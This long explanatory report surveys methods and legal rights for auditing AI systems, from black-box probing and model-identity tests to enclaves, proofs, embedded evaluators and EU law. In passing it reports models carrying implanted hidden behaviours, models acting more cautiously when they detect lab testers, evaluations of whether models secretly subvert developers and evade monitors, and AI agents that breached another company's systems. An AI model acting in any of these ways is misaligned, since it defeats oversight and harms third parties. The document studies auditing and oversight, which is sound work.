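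An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The second method still counts as black-box, and it did better than every tool that examined the model's internals. Some of those tools helped on the easier models. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the agent succeeded only 22% of the time on average.

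So internal access isn't always better than well-designed queries. However, the best method requires control over the raw text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also far weaker than today's best models, which might make better use of either kind of access. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviors added by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

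### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

Query results describe only the system that answered the queries. A company may show auditors a different system from the one it deploys, and even an honest company may update its product during a test. A week after Rhea and colleagues began their audit, Humantic AI noticed it and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined so they could stay neutral. They had no reason to believe the company changed its product in response, but they couldn't rule it out.

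Independent labeled data can help detect a switch. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a gap in selection rates is easy to disguise because it depends only on the decisions, not on whether they are correct. But a system that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of them wrong, so an auditor who knows the right answers can check whether it makes more mistakes than a good model for that task should.

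The auditor has to keep the labeled cases secret. The paper proves that if a company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with, it can always find answers that pass both the fairness test and the accuracy check. A test built on a well-known public dataset therefore offers little protection.

In simulations with US census records and photographs of celebrities, a dishonest company could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups even when the test data were secret. When the researchers increased the number of test cases to 5,000, the company could no longer hide any difference in one of the four set-ups, where the model judged whether a person was smiling. It could still hide some in the other three.

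The difference lies in how hard the task is. If every good model is wrong in about 2% of cases, a system that is wrong in 7% stands out. If good models are wrong in 15% to 25% of cases, an error rate of 20% would not stand out. Predicting who will do well in a job is hard, so this check would probably be weak for hiring tools. It still gives auditors another reason to collect ground truth even when their main concern is bias, because an audit that measures only impact ratios cannot make this check.

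Other tests compare the system with a reference to check whether it is the model it is claimed to be. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves. They sent the same 20 to 25 prompts to the genuine model and to the company's version, about ten times each because language models vary their answers, and compared the texts position by position. If answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do, and by more than chance would explain, the models are probably different.

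In summer 2024, 11 of 31 rented models failed, and each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that one of its researchers co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test. A failure doesn't prove dishonesty, because providers may store the weights with fewer digits to save money, add a hidden watermark to the text, or make a mistake in the settings. It doesn't prove poor quality either, because the size of the difference was only moderately related to how much accuracy on a programming test changed.

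Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to leading models. Of 24 models offered by three of the resellers, 11 failed identity tests. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through the official service, but only about 37% of the time through the resellers. The researchers found 187 academic papers that had used such services. An auditor who used one could publish a damning report about a model they hadn't actually tested.

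Identity tests work best when the two models are very different. In simulations, Gao and colleagues' method detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) makes the more general point that similar models can behave so much alike that tests of their outputs alone are easy to defeat. Harmless differences can also make a test report a swap that never happened. According to *KBF* (2026), a provider's standing instructions or settings can change the outputs enough to complicate the comparison. Cryptographic proofs would be stronger evidence, but only a cooperating company can produce them.

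All these tests also need a genuine reference, which an outsider rarely has for a private product. For a résumé screener, the best reference would be the old scores in the employer's files, which the auditor can compare with the scores from a re-run of the vendor's version.

A match holds only for the period of the test, as Zhang and colleagues warn about their own results. An auditor who still has access can keep some labeled cases private and send them again at irregular intervals. If the answers change, the old error rate may no longer apply, and the auditor can use the same labels to estimate the new one.

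## Supervised access: test laboratories, secure computing and resident evaluators

An auditor who can only send queries cannot be sure which model answered. A company that cooperates can remove much of that doubt without publishing its model. It can send a copy to a test laboratory, run the auditor's code on its own records, attach mathematical proofs to its results, or let the auditor work in its offices. How much the auditor learns depends on who chooses the test cases and questions, and who decides what the final report says.

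### NIST's face recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000. A vendor writes its software to fit NIST's interface and sends NIST a compiled copy, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. The vendor doesn't share its source code or training data. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the vendor never sees, and publishes the results under the vendor's name.

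The photographs come from government records such as visa applications, border crossings and mugshots. The records show which photographs are of the same person, so NIST knows the correct answer for millions of comparisons. For each pair of photographs, the software returns a similarity score, and a score above a threshold counts as a match. A false match treats two people as one, while a false non-match misses a match between two photographs of the same person. Vendors use different scales for their scores, and a more lenient threshold reduces false non-matches by allowing more false matches. NIST therefore sets each product's threshold to give the same low rate of false matches, such as one in a million, and then compares the rates of false non-matches.

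NIST can also calculate error rates by group from the same run, because the records include details such as sex, age, and race or country of birth. Its best-known analysis, from December 2019, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When the software compared two photographs, the false match rate (how often it matched two different people) was often 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. In searches of a large set of photographs for one person, the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

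Those figures are from 2019. NIST still tests new versions and posts results for each one, so a buyer should look up the results for the version on offer.

The arrangement has weak points. Vendors take part voluntarily, and Amazon, for example, did not submit Rekognition for the 2019 analysis. A vendor could also send NIST a better version than the one it sells. And NIST tests the software without the customer's cameras, threshold or staff, so nobody would have learned from its results that Las Vegas police were searching with unsuitable photographs.

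Still, a similar laboratory could have settled most of the argument about Proctorio's exam software. The company objected that outsiders had tested the wrong models on the wrong images, but it could have sent the detector it used to a laboratory with a private collection of webcam images. A laboratory for résumé screeners would be much harder to set up, because it would need résumés from people whose later job performance it knew, including people employers had turned down.

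### Secure rooms and approved code

Sometimes the best test cases are the company's own records, which it may not be able to share. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how the US government handles this problem for its own statistical data. Researchers with a special sworn status enter a secure building without their electronics and analyze the data on a computer there. They leave without their results, and an employee reviews their code, runs it and sends them the output if it passes.

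OpenMined develops software called PySyft, which does something similar over the internet:

- The company loads its records onto a server, along with a fake version of them.
- The auditor downloads the fake version and uses it to write and test the audit code.
- The auditor submits the code, and the company reads it and decides whether to allow it.
- The code runs on the real records, and the auditor downloads the answer and nothing else.

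For the résumé screener, the answer might be two interview rates, or the average performance rating of people who scored above 0.7. The company wouldn't reveal anyone's application.

But the vendor has the scores and the employer has the performance ratings, and neither may trust the other with its data. OpenMined's solution is a secure enclave, a type of chip with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Either company can encrypt its records so that only this chip can read them. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, so both companies can check what will happen to their records before they send them. Each company can veto any use of its data. An auditor could then match scores to outcomes, a comparison most hiring audits lack, without either company seeing the other's file.

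Enclaves add little computing time. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown on Nvidia's Hopper chips of less than 7% for most typical queries to a language model, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Reviewing each auditor's code is probably the greater burden, since a person may have to do it.

This can go wrong in several ways. A company can refuse a question because the answer would embarrass it. The fake records won't contain the strange values that an experienced auditor would notice in the real ones, such as the entry errors in Idaho's Medicaid data. An enclave can't verify that the records are genuine, so an employer that deleted its worst hires from the file would get a valid result from false data. In 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack on these chips that let someone with physical access to a machine extract secret keys using equipment that cost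 less than $1,000. The company may have that access in an audit, since the machine may well be in its own data center.

### Proving which model produced a result

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor relies on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that would change if even one weight changed. The auditor then submits a case, and the company returns the model's output with a proof that a model matching the commitment produces that output from that input. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, which is why cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof.

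If the auditor does this for 1,067 cases with known answers, the resulting error rate belongs to a single model, because the company can't switch to a better one halfway through the test. The company could still deploy a different model afterwards, so people affected by its decisions would need proofs for those decisions too, tied to the same commitment.

The main drawback is how much computation the proofs require. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 1,067 answers one after another would take about 11 days. Newer systems are probably faster, but leading models are much larger. For a simple risk formula such as COMPAS, the calculation is so small that this would hardly matter.

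Other systems prove that a company trained a model as it said it did. They can keep the data private, but generating their proofs also takes a lot of computing. Letting the auditor see some of the training and repeat it takes less computing.

### Re-running parts of the training

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a language model, or train an existing model further on the client's data. The company could skip some of the training or change the settings, then deliver a model with plausible records, and the client couldn't easily tell.

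With ReplayAudit, the company records every training step, meaning every adjustment of the weights, and regularly saves the complete state. This includes the weights, the random number generator and the position in the data, because leaving any of these out could change the steps that follow. When training ends, the company seals the records with cryptographic codes so that it can't alter them later without the auditor noticing. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the records are sealed. The company then reveals the nearest earlier saved state and the data for those steps, and the auditor repeats the calculation, which has to match the records to the last digit.

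If the company cheated in 5 of 200 steps, an auditor who checks 10 steps at random has a 23% chance of picking at least one of them. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to check 74. ReplayAudit is meant to reduce that number by checking more of the steps where the company's own records look unusual, for instance because the weights changed a lot.

Xia and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights and a training run of 100 steps. They calculated how many checks each method needed for a 90% chance of picking an altered step, then timed audits of those sizes.

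| How the company cheated | Checks needed if chosen at random | Checks needed if the auditor favors unusual steps | Change in the median time an audit took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled the learning rate in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Quadrupled the learning rate in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Skipped 5 updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The skipped updates didn't look unusual, so the auditor used most of the checks on unaltered steps. The estimate of the savings is also optimistic, because the researchers decided how many checks to make by using their knowledge of which steps were altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

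They also audited a larger model, with 7 billion weights, after planting three faults. The audit rejected the company's records at a step that reported no change in the weights, when the change should have been about 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for training, but it stopped at the first fault. With sums forced into a fixed order so that every digit matches, the complete system also increased the company's training time for the larger model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

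ReplayAudit comes closer than anything else here to rebuilding a model, because the auditor repeats the developer's training. This requires matching hardware and software, and access to the weights and some of the data. A client can demand that in a contract, but the non-profit examining a résumé screener has nothing to bargain with.

### Honest calculation of the wrong thing

The company in the ReplayAudit experiments was lying about its work, but an honest company can still run a bad test that no proof of computation would expose. The makers of the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have proved that they trained it as described and that it predicted costs accurately. The algorithm would still have missed sick Black patients because cost was the wrong label.

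Epic could likewise have proved that its first sepsis model did well when every score up to discharge counted, but hospitals would not have learned from the proof that the model was probably reacting to clinicians' own suspicions. Xia and colleagues say that a successful audit shows the checked stretches agree with the records, but doesn't establish the quality of the finished model. Their system also doesn't try to catch harmful data that the client and company agreed to use from the start.

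The set-up of a test can also make a capable system look weak. OpenAI warns in its guidance on outside evaluations that a standardized harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks) can understate what the model can do if it lacks features that help with the task. If an auditor wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous, its failure with a poor harness is weak evidence, because it might succeed with a better one.

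Someone still has to judge whether the cases, labels and baseline suit the purpose. Doing that well often requires talking to the people who built the system.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 some developers of the most advanced models began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators examine whether a model follows its developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would catch it if it didn't. They seldom examine whether a product does a customer's job. Testing the safeguards is still a test of functionality in the ordinary sense, because a monitor that searches a model's work for sabotage has a sensitivity and a precision, just as a sepsis alert does.

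Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that external evaluators should work on site in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for a long time, and some of the worst risks come from that use. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an outsider can't test by querying the model.

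Models can behave differently when they recognize a test or a tester. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to be an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are another reason to want records of a model's ordinary work as well as test results.

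On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, responded with a letter listing conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The coalition asked for the same systems, data, tools and spaces that a company's internal assessors have, as well as access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

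In October, METR, a research non-profit in the coalition, made its own case in *A proposal for better informing the public*, which concerns the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had by then published its own principles, which included giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators published them.

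### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on OpenAI's description, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
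|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved versions from training, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's monitors missed | Samples of saved versions, records of the model's behavior in training and tests, monitoring records |
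| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing the inside of the model | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for the findings |

This access is much more than a subscription would buy, and it includes some outside-the-box information, which third-party auditors almost never get. It is still less than an employee has, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it isn't comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

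Transluce isn't taking payment, apart from computing costs, equipment and office space. Such evaluators are closer to contracted auditors, even when they work for free, because they work under an agreement with the company. News reports often call them third parties.

Apollo, one of OpenAI's assessors, can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects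 to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

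### The December dispute over scope

Apollo used that right almost at once. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was limiting Apollo's whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes both statements and a memo in which Nightingale judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

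Outsiders can't tell exactly what OpenAI offered. In its announcement, it promised "selected" models and "relevant" data, both vague terms. Apollo had planned to examine four claims, including one that models had not attempted subversion during internal use. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could not have reached a conclusion about that claim with the access offered, because records from one part of one model's training don't show what employees' copies of other models did. Apollo had warned about this in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

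The dispute was still unresolved on December 5. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), so it did not expect ideal conditions when it joined.

### Six days and seven questions

An earlier investigation had an even narrower scope. After OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, conducted the only outside investigation, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

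The agreement also limited which dates the team could examine. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period as June 26 to July 13, while Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the team to look only at July 7 to 13. The public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for anything outside those limits, such as what the company did in the days after July 13.

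The team still produced a 91-page report, which opens with a useful disclosure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no additional information important to the conclusions. Readers have to take the investigators' word for that, but they at least know whether the investigators think something important is missing. The statement covers only what the team saw, so readers can't tell from it what the team would have found with a broader set of questions.

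### Who controls the report

Access is of limited use to the public if the company decides what evaluators can say. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's raw written reasoning. In return, METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't know what METR would have written without needing approval.

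The terms of the newer agreements are better, at least as written. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which oversees the company, can then act on findings the public can't read, but everyone else has to rely on it.

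In the September proposal, Amodei said Anthropic would also keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what evaluators publish, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavorable, Krywko reports. That right could cover evidence of great public importance. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and NPR says the report, about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development, worried people in the field. If a company redacted the evidence behind a conclusion like that, outsiders could not fully verify the evaluator's work, even though the evaluator had checked an important claim.

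METR has also tried the same exercise at several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. An evaluator that examines four companies depends less on the goodwill of any one of them, and can point out when one refuses something the other three have allowed.

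### Depth of access against independence

Critics disagree about whether evaluators should work inside companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. But he also worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

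Both concerns seem right, and they affect good and bad findings differently. A resident evaluator's report of a serious fault is fairly credible, because the evaluator had social and commercial reasons to stay quiet. A clean report is weaker evidence, because a fault could lie outside the agreed scope, in a message the evaluator couldn't read, or under a redaction. A statement of what the company refused makes a clean report more informative, which is a good reason to insist on one.

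NIST avoids most of this problem. It chooses the test cases, publishes the results, and doesn't need a vendor's permission to report a bad score. Its access to the software is shallow, but that is enough to measure accuracy and differences between groups. Finding out whether a model secretly works against its developers may require much deeper access. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries can sometimes replace looking inside the model, but not for every question. It therefore makes sense to have a few evaluators inside each company and more outside who are independent of it.

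The arrangements also differ in whether they allow an auditor to test functionality, bias or both.

| Arrangement | Functionality | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Test laboratory | Yes, if the laboratory has private cases with known answers | Yes, if it also knows which group each person belongs to |
| Secure room or enclave | Yes, if the records include outcomes that fit the purpose | Yes for selection rates; error rates also need outcomes |
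| Proof of a model's outputs | Only with cases and correct answers from elsewhere | Only with suitable cases, such as paired résumés with different names |
| Replay of training | No, it checks whether the training happened as recorded | No, for the same reason |
| Resident evaluator | Yes, within the agreed scope | Possible, but not part of OpenAI's four assignments |

For the non-profit with the résumé screener, an enclave holding the vendor's scores and the employer's performance ratings would be the most useful of these. The non-profit could check whether people with higher scores did better in the job, and whether that was equally true of men and women. But the enclave would have no performance ratings for applicants the employer rejected, and either company could decline to take part.

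## Legal rights to data, code and models

A judge or regulator may order a company or agency to open its records if it refuses to cooperate. In the United States, several of the most informative orders have come from disputes with governments. A government must give people due process, including a fair chance to contest its decision, before it takes away their liberty, benefits or a protected job. A rejected job applicant has no such constitutional right against a private employer.

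### Teachers who could not check their scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 gave the teacher the lowest of five ratings. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

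SAS kept its code secret from the district as well as the teachers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district never checked the scores and conceded that no teacher could recalculate a score. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce the scores. A teacher would also have needed everyone else's data, because correcting one score could change all the others.

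The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed. He wrote that when a public employer's secret algorithm leaves staff no fair way to contest a decision, a court should strike down the employer's policy and let the vendor keep its secrets. The district then settled. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the teachers' national union, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently test or challenge.

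The teachers never got the formula, and the case didn't establish whether the scores identified good teachers. The judge treated that question as separate from whether SAS had calculated each score correctly by its own rules. The judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores had no rational link to good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had agreed there was pretty good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

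The district could have investigated the link without SAS's code, for instance by comparing teachers' scores with how much their next classes learned. But a teacher facing dismissal needs to know whether her own score is right, and she may need the formula and the data to check it.

### What Idaho had to disclose

In Idaho, people with disabilities obtained the formula that set their Medicaid budgets. The state had called it a trade secret, but a judge ordered its disclosure within weeks of the lawsuit, according to a lawyer for the plaintiffs interviewed in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017).

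Both sides agreed to terms in March 2012. The *Preliminary Injunction* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho allowed participants to copy their own assessments and every version of the budget spreadsheet that the state still had. It also required the state to release the data behind the formula after replacing people's names, a task the state expected to take at least 160 hours. Anyone else could get the spreadsheets and data through a public records request.

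The plaintiffs' experts, who cost about $50,000, could then examine how the state had built the formula. According to the court's 2016 decision, *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the state began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest were missing information or had ID numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, or 21% of the original number. The court said 66% went unused, but it seems to have counted only the records left after the first 1,300 or so were discarded.

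The bad data were a warning sign that some budgets were too low, but the state's own staff supplied better evidence. One manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them, and an analyst put the share at up to 10%. When staff still reconsidered budgets, they raised 62% of those they reviewed, though people presumably asked for a review mainly when their budget seemed too low. The state had never checked how many budgets were too low.

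The judge ruled that the system violated due process. The disclosures had allowed a partial test of whether the system worked, but the formula alone could not have shown how much help anyone needed, and the most useful figures came from questioning officials under oath.

The copyrighted booklet that assessors used remained harder to get. Its publisher argued that copying would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers. The court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) made the budget records public but not the booklet. For hearings, the judge proposed showing participants only the relevant pages, under a protective order limiting who could see them and what they could do with them.

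A similar dispute arose over the manual for a later assessment. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that one option the judge offered was to use independent assessors, who could read the manual, help people challenge their results and testify for them. People would then benefit from an expert's access without seeing the secret manual themselves.

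### Source code in a murder case

Criminal defendants have an especially strong claim to access because they may go to prison. In 2017 police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, which makes the DNA-analysis software TrueAllele. The software linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for its source code so they could challenge its reliability before trial.

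*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021) describes the company's first offer to let a defense expert inspect its code. The expert could view the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes, and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the agreement. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The defense expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that these terms would not let him run the code.

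The appeals court ruled for Pickett. In New Jersey, a defendant who faces evidence from novel software of this kind and shows a particular need can get the source code and the records of its design, testing and bugs under a protective order. The trial judge must consider the reasons and any expert support for the request, how specific the request is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case.

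The court relied partly on earlier code reviews. According to a brief from Upturn, a group that works on fairness in technology, Adams examined a New York City program called FST and found that its code did not implement the methods used in the city's validation studies. The court also wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix after its makers had to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) responded that the briefs made some incorrect claims about its software.

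Cybergenetics argues that more than forty validation studies have established TrueAllele's reliability without anyone needing the source code. This argument has some merit, because running the program on DNA from known people measures how often it is wrong, which reading the code does not. But Upturn pointed out in its brief that the version used against Pickett was newer than every study the company and the state had cited. An expert who could read that version's code and run it on known samples could look for mistakes and measure how often they affected the results.

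Other judges have refused such requests, including one in Missouri whose ruling Cybergenetics lists. The company has since let some defense experts review the code, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an account favorable to TrueAllele.

### Access powers in the EU's AI Act

A lawsuit usually comes after the harm. The EU's AI Act instead gives regulators standing powers over "high-risk" systems, which include tools that filter job applications. The main provisions on access are these:

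- **Article 74** gives market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can get the source code only with a reasoned request, when they need it to judge compliance and when tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.
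- **Article 77**, as adopted in 2024, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documentation. If that isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organize a test of the system.
- **Annex VII** covers notified bodies, the organizations that governments authorize to certify products. They can get the data sets they need and run their own tests. If all other reasonable means fail, they can request the trained model and its parameters.
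- **Articles 91 and 92** cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk, evaluate the model through an interface or its source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this.
- **Article 78** requires the authorities and certifiers to protect trade secrets, including source code.

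A notified body will rarely examine a résumé screener, because Article 43 lets vendors of hiring tools assess their own compliance. Outside certification matters more for biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices.

These powers could support a functionality test, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and vendors to declare their accuracy. But Article 74 lists the data used to develop a system, while testing a hiring tool requires data on how well the people it selected did the job. Article 72 requires vendors to collect data on performance in use, yet a vendor may never see the employer's performance ratings.

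The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Until then, authorities have little to enforce with Article 74. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026.

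None of these articles gives a non-profit the right to see data, code or a model. It can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority may not investigate.

### Researchers and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders broader rights, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers apply to a national regulator for a platform's non-public data. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator vets them and sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an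 alternative.

The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as discrimination or the spread of illegal content, or what platforms do about them. A study of whether a résumé screener picks good employees would not qualify. But LinkedIn is covered, so a university team could ask for data on which users see which job ads. Researchers could also test functionality, such as whether a platform's filter catches illegal content.

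Researchers could not apply for non-public data until October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Enforcement began with public data, which Article 40 also lets non-profits study without full vetting. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard to get. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

The Act gives stronger rights to auditors hired by platforms. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit and entitles the auditor to all relevant data, access to the premises and answers to questions. Under Article 72, the Commission can order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them.

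### Audit laws and the White House accord

In 2026 three US states passed laws on audits of advanced AI. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarizes them. The group supports such laws and advised legislators on some of them.

Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the results. California created a registry of AI auditors, banned unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits, and called for working groups to write standards. Virginia told a state commission to study licensing. Depending on how broadly California interprets "AI audit", its ban could also cover journalists and academics, who often test systems without being hired to do so.

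The Illinois audits support a law about catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to reveal whether a product built on the model does what a customer needs. Although people call them third-party audits, the developer has to arrange them. The law may produce useful reports for the public, but it doesn't entitle a non-profit to conduct its own audit.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap matters to anyone reading the reports. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies'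 internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know which standards to apply.

The table compares the access that the EU laws and the accord give to different examiners.

| Rules | Regulators | Auditors and certifiers working with the company | Journalists, academics and non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Documents and data sets; source code as a last resort | Data sets, and the trained model as a last resort, where the system needs a notified body | A right to complain |
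| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents, and the model or its source code | No general right of access | No right of access |
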